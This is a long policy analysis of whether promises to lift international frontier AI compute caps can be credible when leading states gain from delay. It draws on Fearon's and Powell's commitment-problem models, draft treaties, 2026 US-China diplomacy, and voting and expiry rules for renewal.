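# Making promised sunsets on frontier AI restrictions credible when incumbents gain from delay

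## What is restricted, who is asked to wait, and what is promised

A sunset is a provision that ends a restriction on a set date or once a set condition holds. In AI governance, sunsets are discussed for limits on frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building more capable ones. Researchers and some politicians want states to agree on such limits because they fear what the next systems could do. Agreeing would burden some states more than others. The leading companies are in a few countries, above all the United States and China, while most other states are well behind and some of them hope to catch up. A promised sunset is an offer to those who are behind that the limits will end later if they accept them now.

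By the time a restriction is due to end, the incumbents (the states and companies at the frontier when the restrictions began) may prefer to keep it, because their rivals have stood still and another year of waiting does the incumbents little harm. They might renew the restriction, dispute whether the condition holds, or put off the decision. These are all forms of stalling, which means keeping a restriction past its promised end. A restricted state, one that accepts limits while behind the frontier in return for the promise, can foresee stalling before it signs, and may therefore reject a bargain that would have suited everyone if the promise had been reliable.

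As of the start of December 2026, the promised sunset is only a proposal. No known agreement between states caps frontier AI development, so there is no end date to honor.

### Training compute and the cap

Most treaty proposals base their limits on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews these proposals and the case for this measure. More compute tends to produce a more capable model, and outsiders can find and count compute because it comes from physical chips with a concentrated supply chain. However, the link between compute and capability is an observed regularity, and some researchers distrust compute as a proxy for risk.

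Existing rules already use training compute as a threshold. The European Union's AI Act classes general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as posing "systemic risk", and a Biden administration executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26. A compute cap is stricter than these thresholds, which trigger duties, because it sets a legal limit on the training compute of any one model. The thresholds in treaty proposals also tend to be lower than those in legislation. Scholefield and colleagues found figures from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range.

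The fullest worked example comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects human extinction if superintelligence is built with anything like present methods. MIRI defines artificial superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty with two thresholds for training compute. The treaty would ban training any model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Developers would need approval and have to accept monitoring for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, but not for smaller ones.

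The upper limit is a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the old American one. Scher and colleagues point out that it would have ruled out both DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24. They chose a cautious number because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and because they think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

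The draft's enforcement rules cover even smaller actors, requiring anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (an Nvidia chip for AI work) to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, an amount a university or mid-sized company could spend. Inspectors would at first have standing physical access to the chips. The draft also restricts research into better training algorithms, because developers could otherwise respond to a ban on large training runs by getting more out of small ones.

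An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, governs all this. Scher and colleagues would let others join, particularly states with significant power or specific leverage over AI development, but they want few parties to have a say over changes so that the agreement can adapt quickly. For a restricted state, who controls changes matters as much as the 10^24 threshold, because the thresholds can change after the agreement takes effect and the two governments with the most to gain from their position would decide on the change. The halt has no fixed length, and Scher and colleagues think it could last decades.

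A promise to raise a cap faces a further difficulty, because almost all the discussion of revising thresholds concerns lowering them. As algorithms improve, a developer needs less compute to reach a given level of ability, so a fixed cap slowly becomes more permissive. Regulators who want to hold the risk constant have to lower it. Scholefield and colleagues cite one draft treaty under which the parties would meet at least once a year to review the figure, and a separate recommendation to revise such thresholds every couple of months. A restricted state that signed expecting the cap to rise might therefore go through several reviews at which the leaders had respectable technical grounds for lowering it.

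### Three designs

A long halt to frontier AI development depends on the cooperation of states that are now behind. Scher and colleagues roughly estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The leaders therefore have to offer the states behind them something or threaten them with something. Scher and colleagues suggest offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, with economic sanctions for states that need more persuading. A sunset would be a different kind of inducement, and its value depends heavily on who is allowed to do what before the restrictions end.

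The simplest design is an equal cap, which sets the same ceiling for every state, as in the MIRI draft. Every state formally has to wait, but the cap preserves the ranking at the top because it restricts new training and leaves existing AI in use. For example, if a cap of 10^24 FLOP begins when one state has a model trained with 10^26 FLOP and another state's best model took 10^23, the second state can still train a model with ten times the compute of its best. That model would have a hundredth of the compute of the one its rival continues to use. When the cap ends, the first state resumes training with a lead.

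Under an equal cap, leading states give up the chance to pull further ahead, and states below the cap get time to reach it. Scher and colleagues count the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan. Of the three designs, this one gives incumbents the most reason to want the restriction to end, at least as long as they believe they would win a resumed race, but if they come to doubt that, the cap protects them from losing one.

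In a two-tier regime, the leaders are exempt and keep developing AI while only the other states are capped, so the gap can widen while those states wait. Scher and colleagues list racing ahead while slowing opponents as a competitor to their own approach. The closest existing policy is the export controls on AI chips that the United States imposed without China's agreement. Nvidia's second-tier H200 is the best chip that China may buy, and only under licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A rule announced on 16 November 2026 extends the limits to data centres abroad where Chinese firms could rent computing power. It requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies with headquarters in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show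 Warmth at APEC*.

Head Topics also reports an interview in which President Donald Trump suggested that Chinese buyers might get Nvidia's Blackwell chips after two or three years, when newer chips have overtaken them. This passing comment comes close to a promised sunset, though it binds nobody. It also shows an ambiguity that any two-tier promise would have to settle. Lifting a restriction can mean letting the restricted state have what the leaders had when the limits began, or letting it compete with them on equal terms. Under the first meaning, the leaders could keep their promise and still stay ahead indefinitely.

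The remaining design is a joint international project in which a shared laboratory is allowed to build the most capable systems and everyone else stays under a cap. Scholefield and colleagues describe several versions.

- The Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would be the only body allowed to develop models above 10^24 FLOP.
- The Joint AI Safety Laboratory (JAISL) would take over at 10^23 FLOP and would also do research on safety. Above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP even the laboratory would have to stop.
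- A third proposal replaces the numbers with levels of risk. A joint laboratory works above a "tolerable" level, and nobody works above an "unacceptable" one until adequate safety and control mechanisms exist.

Under a joint project, unlike the two-tier regime, the companies of the leading states wait too. Whether a state that is behind also waits depends on its role in the joint laboratory. If its scientists work there and it shares in the results, it loses less from the cap at home. If the staff, chips and site all come from the leading states, the project is still a two-tier regime, even if it is called international. The promise would also change to one of ending a monopoly, and the people who run the monopoly would be asked to end it.

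### How far politics has come

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the industry to pace frontier AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) restates its three steps: companies should give outside evaluators the same access as employees; democratic governments and industry should together govern the pace of AI; and the United States should seek coordination with China on safety without relaxing export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step. That same month OpenAI, its main competitor, paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work. At the end of September Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which according to Amodei advocates steps similar to his first. The accord is voluntary, and the Associated Press (September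 2026) presented it as an agreement by the firms to police themselves.

Under these measures, no state would wait in exchange for a promise. In Amodei's third step, China would cooperate on safety while the chip controls stay in place, and he doesn't say in his summary when they might end. He also rejects a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, in part because he thinks authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. A government that shared this view would always have a reason to keep limits on such a state, even after the date it had agreed to lift them.

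Ideas about lifting restrictions began to appear on 30 November, in proposals about companies. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that one of Amodei's principles for legislation is a waiting period of about 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a much more capable model to improve the next generation. The responsible agency could extend this period, so even a three-month restriction raises the question of who may extend it and on what grounds. Mynavi News also reports that Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January 2027, and will wait longer if its safety work is not far enough along. Anthropic decides when its own delay ends, which a restricted state would not be able to do.

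OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote in a post reprinted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) that these limits "can increase over time" as confidence in safety measures and human capabilities grow. He gave no date, and he called it a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot.

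Governments have agreed on less with each other. In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (the Trump administration's preferred term for AI is superintelligence), which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue was meant to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and to set up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents. He said Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, would advance it at their meeting in Shenzhen (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

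The two presidents met on 19 November. The Chinese account of the talks included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. Bessent said the next day that both presidents wanted humans involved in any military decision that AI makes. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes that understanding. Press coverage of the Shenzhen talks focuses on the presidents' conversation and does not make clear whether the dialogue held its own session. The presidents are expected to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

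Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes Trump as saying that he and Xi both want "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though he would not accept rules that destroyed trillions of dollars of value. In the same report, Bessent says the United States is ahead in the AI race and must stay ahead. Both statements could be sincere, and a state weighing an American promise to lift restrictions later would have to consider both.

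Some people would not want restrictions with a sunset. Some think limits should have no end date, because the date could arrive before anyone knows how to build such systems safely. Calls for outright prohibition lean this way, including Miotti's (2026) *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* and, as VOA reports, Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari's demand that Congress pause advanced development and ban superintelligence. Others think states should not impose limits at all, because they would forfeit the technology's benefits. Trump has come close to this view in declaring that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

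## Why a promise to lift restrictions later is hard to believe

A restricted state can doubt the leaders' promise without thinking they are lying. The political scientist James Fearon gave the standard account of why in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He asked why states fight, given that war is costly and some settlement should always exist that leaves both sides better off than fighting would. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which all sides prefer a bargain, but one of them will later gain by breaking it and cannot bind itself now.

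In Fearon's version, each state knows exactly what the other wants, and nobody's aims change. They still distrust each other because one side will have a reason to break the deal, and no authority stands above them to enforce it. Better inspection therefore doesn't solve the problem. Inspectors who count chips can tell a restricted state what the leader is doing today, but not what it will choose to do in five years.

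### How a shift in power defeats a bargain

Fearon's model has two states that divide a territory again and again. State A is rising. Its chance of winning a war is p₁ now and will be p₂, a higher number, from the next period on. Once it is stronger, A will demand a share that leaves State B only just willing to accept rather than fight. B can foresee this. The most A can offer today is the whole territory for one period, and B still prefers to attack at once if

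δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Here c is B's cost of fighting, measured on a scale where holding the whole territory for one period is worth 1. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a state gives to the next period relative to the present one. With δ = 0.9 and c = 1, the right-hand side is 0.01. If A's chance of winning rises from 0.4 to 0.45, the left-hand side is 0.005 and B stays at peace. If A's chance rises from 0.4 to 0.6 instead, the left-hand side is 0.14 and B attacks.

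B attacks because it dislikes the peace terms it would have to accept from a stronger A, not because it expects A to invade later. Fearon's example is 1914, when German and Austrian leaders feared that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise restraint to avoid a preventive attack, but the promise would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. Fearon doubts that this fear alone caused the war, though it made Berlin more willing to risk it.

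Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found the same mechanism in coups, civil wars and other conflicts. In each, the two sides are dividing a stream of benefits, and either can act alone to lock in a share of it, at the price of destroying some. A side that is weak now and will soon be strong has to buy off its opponent. It can hand over what it has today and promise part of the future, but nobody will believe a promise to accept less later than it could then take by force. Write M₁ and M₂ for the amounts that the rising side and its opponent can each lock in alone, and B for the value of everything there is to divide. The bargain fails when

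δM₁(next period) − M₁(now) > B − [M₁(now) + M₂(now)]

The bargaining surplus is what two parties save by agreeing. When the shift in power between them is larger than that surplus, the bargain collapses even though both want it.

A restricted state has the most bargaining power just before it signs, because the leaders need its consent. It can refuse, fund its own frontier program or side with the leaders' rivals. After several years of waiting, these threats are weaker, and in a two-tier regime the leaders have also moved further ahead.

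Suppose, using invented numbers and ignoring discounting, that advanced AI will yield 200 units of benefit, 10 before the sunset date and 190 after it. If the restricted state refuses to sign, it can secure 60 for itself and the leader can secure 120, while the race between them destroys the other 20. Both would prefer a deal that gave 70 to the restricted state and 130 to the leader. By the sunset date, however, the leader has become strong enough to secure 145 of the remaining 190 whatever the other state does. The leader can therefore credibly offer at most 10 now and 45 later, a total of 55, so the restricted state does better by refusing. The deal fails because the leader's position improves by 25, from 120 to 145, which is more than the 20 saved by avoiding the race. If it had improved by only 15, the credible offer would have been 65 and the restricted state would have signed.

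Leaders have a similar fear about the restricted states. Once an equal cap ends, states that caught up while it was in force may overtake the leader or build systems without the precautions it thinks necessary. Even if they sincerely promised to do neither, they could change their minds after the sunset, so the leader has no more reason to rely on their promise than they have to rely on the leader's. Each fear makes the other worse, because a leader that expects its rivals to overtake it gains more from delaying the sunset, and the restricted states know this when they decide whether to sign.

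### When the bargain is over power itself

In the preventive-war model, power shifts by itself, for example through economic growth. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) examines cases where the thing states are dividing is itself a source of power. Its main case is territory, but it also mentions firms that bargain over market shares under the threat of a price war, in which a firm with a larger share would do better.

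A cap on AI compute determines who may build the most capable systems, and those systems bring revenue, military strength and perhaps faster AI research. A state that agrees to wait gives up part of the strength it would later need to insist on the end date. Finland faced a similar choice in 1939, when the Soviet Union asked for some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they believed he would use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed.

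In each period of Fearon's model, one state proposes a division of territory, and the other accepts or fights with the strength its previous holdings give it. If the chance of winning changes smoothly with territory, the states never fight. Instead, the proposer repeatedly takes a slice just small enough that the other state doesn't find it worth fighting over. In the simplest case, where a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, each slice is c(1 − δ)². With the same values as before, the proposer takes 1 percent of the territory per period until the other state has nothing left. If territory had no effect on power, the proposer could take 10 percent at once but would then stop. States thus resist more strongly when territory brings power, but they can still lose all of it.

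This suggests that the leader could stall without ever openly refusing to lift the limits. It could extend them three months at a time, with each extension too short for a restricted state to justify leaving the agreement.

The result changes if power shifts suddenly. Where holding a mountain pass or a river gives a sudden military advantage, a state may prefer war to any concession. In Fearon's model a jump in power of any size can have this effect, but Powell found that this depends on how one counts the losses from war. If war destroys a fixed fraction d of the benefits, the jump has to be at least d/(1 − d) to make war certain. For example, if war destroyed a fifth of the benefits, the chance of winning would have to jump by at least 25 percentage points. A comparable jump in AI might come with the first system able to do most AI research without people.

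The outcome also depends on how much a small advantage in resources improves the odds of winning. If it improves them greatly, Fearon's weaker state shrinks to nothing or nearly nothing, but if it improves them only slightly, the two sides settle into a rough balance. AI could resemble the first case. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks how the United States could credibly promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, and notes that a small initial lead in AI may compound into a much larger one.

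### What incumbents gain from delay

The most obvious gain for incumbents is market power. A cap keeps out the rival that would have trained a better model, so customers have fewer alternatives. In a 2026 article for Mint, three professors at the University of California, Berkeley, concede that developers of frontier models could become "privileged monopolists" unless regulation stops them from exploiting their market power. The concession carries some weight because they argue in the same article that a global pause in frontier training is feasible and could last.

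Incumbents would also earn more from the models they already have. New models soon replace old ones, so a developer has little time to recover what it spent on training. Under a pause, the old model would keep selling, and its developer would not have to pay for a successor. The Berkeley paper adds that chips designed around a single model would become more attractive, since the model would not go out of date so quickly.

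Governments would value a military lead in AI. Patell and Guest point to awards, with a ceiling of $200 million, that the US government has used to seek AI for military use from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Rival governments may see a military lead even where a company's ties to its government are weak. For example, Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, whose AlphaGo program beat the best human Go players, as an extension of American state power.

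The value of controlling standards is harder to estimate. While only the incumbents' models are in wide use, other companies build products around those models and evaluators design tests on them. After several years, the accepted definition of a safe system may closely resemble the systems the incumbents sell. If the end of the restriction depends on new entrants meeting that standard, the incumbents also influence the sunset.

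Delay also hurts incumbents, who lose the income and prestige of the models they would have built. Under an equal cap, this loss could cancel most of what they gain from delay. In a two-tier regime, the leaders keep building, so they lose much less.

### The stalling condition

On the day the limits are due to end, the leader can lift them or stall. Take lifting as the baseline, worth zero. If the leader stalls, it succeeds with probability q. Success brings G, its private gain from delay after subtracting what the delay costs it, and S, the real safety benefit of delay. The attempt also costs the leader F, the expected forfeit, and R, the future cooperation that other states withdraw. Assume that it loses F and R whether or not the attempt succeeds. Stalling is then worth q(G + S) − F − R, and it pays when

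q(G + S) > F + R

For example, a leader might have an even chance of success (q = 0.5), a private gain of 100 (G = 100), no safety reason to wait (S = 0), no forfeit (F = 0) and 20 units of cooperation to lose (R = 20). The leader stalls because the expected gain of 50 exceeds the loss of 20, for an expected net gain of 30. To prevent this, an agreement would have to push q below 0.2, cut G below 40 or raise F above 30.

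The restricted state can make the same calculation before it signs. Suppose it loses 50 by waiting and gains 80 if the limits end on the promised date. With a reliable promise, it comes out 30 ahead. If it expects the leader to stall with an even chance of success, the expected gain falls to 40 and signing would leave it 10 worse off, so it refuses. The leader then gets no restriction at all, even if it meant to keep its word when it made the offer. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that a plan that is best for its author when announced is no longer best when it is time to act. They know it best from monetary policy.

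The proposed devices act on different terms of the condition.

| Device | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Expiry and default rules | Lower q if the restriction lapses unless the parties agree to renew it |
| Measurable conditions | Lower q by leaving less to dispute |
| Independent judges | Lower q by taking the decision away from the leader |
| Escrow | Lowers q if a third party can release the asset over the leader's objection |
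| Bonds | Raise F |
| Reciprocal obligations | Raise R and lower G, because restricted states stop complying when the leader stalls |
| Domestic law | Lowers q if an extension needs a legislature's approval, and raises F if breaking the promise is costly at home |

The terms can change between signing and the sunset date. Patell and Guest call one version of this the power shift problem. If AI brings very rapid economic growth, a sum that looks enormous today may later seem trivial. In the example, a forfeit of 40 would raise the leader's costs to 60 and stop it from stalling for a gain, G, of 100. If G had grown to 300 by the sunset date, the left-hand side would be 150 and the same forfeit would no longer stop the leader from stalling.

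A promise to lift restrictions later is also hard to believe because of the type shift problem, in which the government's aims change. New people take office, or the same people become more ambitious as their options grow. A restricted state that signs with one government may therefore have to rely on another to lift the limits.

### When a longer delay is the right decision

Sometimes a leader should extend the limits because the systems that would follow are still dangerous. Suppose two leaders each have q = 0.5 and costs of 20, but one has G = 100 and S = 0, while the other has G = 0 and S = 100. Both expect 50 from an extension, so both extend and say they are doing it for safety. A restricted state sees the same decision and hears the same reason from each.

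The leader knows more than anyone else about the systems it has built and tested. But an opportunistic leader would also claim to have found a danger, so the claim alone proves little. This is Fearon's other explanation for war, private information combined with a reason to misrepresent it. In Fearon's model, one state can describe its costs of fighting before the other makes a demand. He shows that the announcement changes neither the demand nor the risk of war, at least when the state making the demand does not choose at random.

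Evidence would be more convincing than an announcement, but the leader may have good reasons not to show it. Before the 1904 war with Russia, Japanese leaders knew that their forces were better than the Russians thought. The Russians had no reason to believe them if they simply said so, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder. A leader that has found a dangerous ability in an AI system faces a similar problem, because a full demonstration could teach others how to reproduce it.

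Raising the penalty doesn't help outsiders tell the two leaders apart either. With a forfeit of 40, the total cost of extending is 60, so both leaders lift the limits on time, even though another year might have prevented an accident. Outsiders would learn more from an offer to give up the profits of the extra delay, because it removes G and leaves S in place. A sincere leader could make this offer with little loss, but it would remove an opportunistic leader's reason to stall.

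Even that would not catch every case, because a leader can confuse its own advantage with everyone's safety. If it believes, as Amodei does, that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, it will count keeping its lead as part of S, while a restricted state that is behind would count it as G.

### Paying early, moving in steps and slowing the shift

If promises of later benefits are hard to believe, the leader can provide more at the start, for example by giving restricted states access to approved models and computing power on the day they sign. In the example with 200 units, the leader already hands over everything available before the sunset date, and its offer of 55 still falls short of the 60 the restricted state needs to sign. Suppose the parties could bring another 10 units forward, so that 20 came before the date and 180 after it. If the leader could still secure the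 same proportion of the later benefits, about 137 units, its credible offer would rise to about 63 and the restricted state would sign. However, a state that has already received its benefits may leave the agreement, so the leader would have to rely on that state's promise to stay.

The leader can also give up some of the power that makes its promise doubtful. Fearon raised this possibility, and Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, worked it out in a two-period model. In the model, states that can bargain freely over the resources that determine their future strength never fight in equilibrium, however large the expected shift in power would otherwise have been. His examples include the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The United States was on course to overtake the British navy, and the treaty limited the fleets of five powers and involved destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished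 ones. In the AI example, the leader could have made its promise believable by giving up enough computing power that it could secure only 135 of the later units.

Computing power resembles ships in that other states can count it and the leader can hand it over, but Chadefaux lists experience, training and knowledge among the things a state usually cannot transfer or give up. He thinks this is less serious than it looks, because know-how is of little use without material resources. One formula he suggests is power = MᵃI¹⁻ᵃ, where M is material capabilities, I is immaterial ones and a is the weight of the material part. A state can offset gains in know-how by giving up material. But if the two have equal weight and the leader's know-how doubles, it has to give up half of its material to keep its power the same. A leader making rapid progress in algorithms would therefore have to hand over more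 and more chips.

He identifies other limits. A state that gives up a source of power also loses any wealth it produces, and he doubts that China would slow its growth merely to reassure its neighbours. A bargain can also fail when the rising state cares less about the future than the declining one, because the rising state is then unwilling to make large concessions now. For this reason, a country that leads in AI would be a difficult partner if its government looked no further than the next election.

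Moving in small steps reduces what the leader can gain by breaking its word on any single date. Suppose the parties lift the restriction in ten stages, each carrying 10 of the 100 units of private gain from delay. Stalling at one stage is worth 5, less than the 20 units of cooperation the leader would lose, so it lifts that part of the restriction. This works only if the leader can't use one missed stage to hold up all the rest, and it is less reliable towards the end, when less cooperation remains to lose. Fearon's point about sudden jumps also applies. If a single stage would let other states build systems that can do AI research, and it carries 80 of the 100 units, stalling there is worth 40 and the leader stops.

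Powell's condition compares the shift in power in each period with the surplus, so slowing the shift makes a promise to lift restrictions easier to believe. In the example, the leader gains 25 units of strength over a single wait, which is too much for a surplus of 20. If the wait were split in two, a gain of 12 or 13 in each part would be small enough, provided the surplus stayed about the same and the parties could revise the deal in between. Capping the leader as well as the others would also reduce the shift, which favors an equal cap over a two-tier regime, although the leader would still learn from the systems it was already using.

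### The objection from repeated dealings

States deal with each other repeatedly, so a leader that breaks one promise will find it harder to make the next. Mint, the Berkeley paper, relies on this when it describes a pause as a repeated game in which states monitor each other and the losses from a broken agreement may far exceed the immediate gains. In terms of the stalling condition, Mint's claim is that R is large.

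The value of future cooperation may well be enough to make the leader keep its promise. Suppose cooperation is worth 5 units a year to the leader, starting next year and continuing forever. With a discount factor of 0.95, the present value of that cooperation, R, is 95. This is well above the 50 the leader would gain by stalling, so it keeps its promise without any bond or judge. With a discount factor of 0.9, R falls to 45 and the leader stalls. A modest difference in patience therefore reverses the result. According to the Berkeley paper, policymakers in the United States and China may lack the patience to sustain cooperation.

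A long future can also make it harder to reach an agreement. In a later paper, *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon separates the bargaining over a deal from its enforcement. The longer states expect to live with the terms, the more they gain by holding out for better ones. Restricted states and leaders that expected the sunset to bind for decades might spend years arguing over the date.

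The more serious reply is that a decisive lead could end the repeated dealings. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, though each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Meeting every day does not help them, because the one who is shot cannot retaliate. Patell and Guest similarly argue that states can use repeated dealings to hold each other to account over AI only if they expect future opportunities to do so. If the patient leader whose R was 95 has an even chance of no longer needing the others after the sunset date, the expected loss of cooperation falls to 47.5, which is below 50, so the leader stalls after all.

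The strength of this reply depends on whether such a lead is possible. Patell and Guest say this is not at all clear, and that rivals might expect any American advantage to be temporary. In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) say that economic shifts large and rapid enough to cause preventive wars are exceedingly rare. If AI changes the balance between states as slowly as most earlier technologies did, leaders' ordinary concern for their reputation may be enough to make them keep the promise. But leaders most want frontier restrictions on the systems they expect to change that balance quickly, and reputation is least likely to hold leaders to a sunset on those restrictions.

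## Expiry dates, default rules and votes on renewal

If concern for reputation is not enough to make the leaders honor a sunset, the agreement itself has to make stalling harder. The easiest way is to specify an end date and who may move it. These rules affect q, the chance that stalling succeeds. In the running example, a leader gains 100 from delay and loses 20 in cooperation. When q is 0.5, the expected gain from stalling is 50, so the leader stalls. If a renewal rule cuts q to 0.1, the expected gain falls to 10, which is less than the loss of 20, and the leader lifts the limits on time.

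An end date does little unless the agreement also sets a default rule for what happens to the restriction if the parties make no decision. A leader that wants delay only has to prevent a decision if the restriction continues by default, but it has to win a renewal vote if the restriction lapses by default.

### Who can block what

The effect of a default depends on how many votes a decision requires. Suppose 20 states sign an agreement. Eight of them, the leaders and their close partners, want to keep the restriction past its expiry date, and the other 12 are restricted states. If every state votes, the leaders' group needs the following number of restricted states to vote with it to keep the restriction in force.

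| Votes needed for a decision | Continues unless lifted | Lapses unless renewed |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority (11 of 20) | 2 | 3 |
| Two-thirds supermajority (14 of 20) | 0 | 6 |
| Double majority (11 of 20, including 7 of the 12 restricted states) | 2 | 7 |
| Unanimity | 0 | 12 |

A high voting threshold protects restricted states if the restriction lapses by default, but makes the restriction harder to lift if it continues by default. In the extreme case, lifting it requires every member's consent, so a single leading state can keep it in force. One member's power to keep a measure in force by blocking the decision to end it is called a reverse veto. The reverse veto prolonged the United Nations sanctions on Iraq in the 1990s, and the negotiators of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal deliberately built one into the vote on restoring sanctions.

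An agreement with no terms on ending comes close to this extreme. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, quoted in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), the parties can end a treaty either as its terms provide or if they all consent. If the treaty has no terms on ending or leaving, a party may normally withdraw only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it.

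The Washington Naval Treaty went to the other extreme by letting any one party end it for all of them after about 14 years, with two years' notice and no reason given. Japan did so. A restricted state with that power would not need to trust the leaders' promise to lift the limits, but the leaders would have to rely on every restricted state to keep the limits for as long as they were needed.

A simple majority is easy to manipulate. In the example, the leaders' group needs votes from three restricted states, which it could win over with exemptions or cheap chips. If it instead brought in five more partners, it would have 13 of 25 votes and could renew the restriction without any restricted state. A double majority prevents this because the restricted states' votes are counted separately, but the agreement then has to list those states and define when a state comes off the list.

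Requiring unanimity for renewal would make the promise very reliable, but any one of the 12 restricted states could end the limits even when the other 19 signatories thought the danger was obvious, or demand large concessions for its vote. Under the double majority, restricted states could block renewal only if at least six of them refused.

Unlike a fixed penalty, a vote can treat a leader with real evidence of danger differently from one that only wants to stay ahead. Restricted states would suffer from an AI disaster too, so good evidence should persuade some of them. Suppose such evidence raises the chance of winning a renewal vote from 0.1 to 0.6. A leader with a safety benefit of 100 and no private gain then expects 60 from asking and gives up 20 to ask, while an opportunistic leader without evidence still expects only 10. A vote loses this advantage if the evidence is too dangerous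 to show to the voters.

### How long a renewable restriction lasts

Let T be the length of a term and r the chance that the parties renew the restriction each time it comes up. The first term is certain, the second happens with probability r, the third with probability r², and so on. The expected duration is therefore

T(1 + r + r² + …) = T/(1 − r)

A restriction with a five-year term lasts 25 years on average if the probability of renewal at each expiry is 0.8. The average is 10 years if that probability is 0.5 and 50 years if it is 0.9. Individual durations vary widely: at 0.8, one restriction in five ends at its first expiry date, but about a third are still in force after the fifth, at 25 years. A restricted state that could accept a five-year wait should ask what it would lose by waiting 25.

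Shorter terms don't necessarily help. A restriction with a one-year term, renewed each year with probability 0.96, also lasts 25 years on average, and leaders may well find it easier to win a short extension than a long one. Similarly, Fearon's weaker state gave up its territory in slices because no single slice was worth a fight.

Limiting the number of extensions is more effective. If the parties can renew a five-year term only once, and do so with probability 0.8, the restriction lasts nine years on average and at most ten. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, similarly had a ten-year term and an extension of at most five years. The two governments used the extension, and the treaty has expired, though Russia had already suspended its participation.

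### Five years or no limit

Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, recommends that a compute cap signed by the NATO states and China expire after five years. During that time, the parties would set up an organization to propose relaxation conditions, which are tests that, once met, raise or remove a limit on AI development. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions by then, they could agree to extend the cap for two years or end it. A party could also withdraw because of extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice, which is roughly how long the fastest construction of a frontier data center has taken so far.

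Finke does not say what happens if the parties agree neither to extend nor to end the agreement. Since it "should end after 5 years", the natural reading is that it lapses, but a treaty would have to specify this, as well as whether the parties could extend the agreement more than once. If the chance of extension were 0.8 each time, the cap would last 6.6 years on average with only one extension allowed, and 13 years with no limit on extensions.

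Those figures apply only if the parties never agree on conditions. If they do agree, the default changes and the cap stays until someone finds that the conditions have been met. A leader that wanted delay would therefore have good reason to agree in year five, provided the conditions were hard enough to meet. Finke's plan protects restricted states from this by requiring the parties' consent. But Finke also suggests that a chosen subset of signatories could decide if full agreement looked unlikely, and a restricted state outside that subset would lose this protection.

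Developers who expect the cap to end on a fixed date could spend the last years before it preparing to race, for example by building data centers and stockpiling chips. Finke notes that the parties might have to widen the restrictions to cover such preparations, which would make the agreement harder to enforce. The problem gets worse as the promise becomes more credible, because developers have little reason to prepare for a date that will probably slip. Raising the cap gradually, as Finke envisages, would reduce the advantage of being ready on the first day. Restricted states would find limits on preparation harder to accept, since they have the most to build before they can compete.

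The more basic objection to a fixed date is that it doesn't depend on how much danger remains. Finke rates rules on verifiability, precedent, preservation of sovereignty and accuracy, meaning how well a rule tracks whether the parties have dealt with the risks. Finke considers accuracy the most important of the four, and a fixed time limit scores low on it, though high on verifiability and precedent. The date in the plan therefore serves mainly as a deadline for agreeing on something better.

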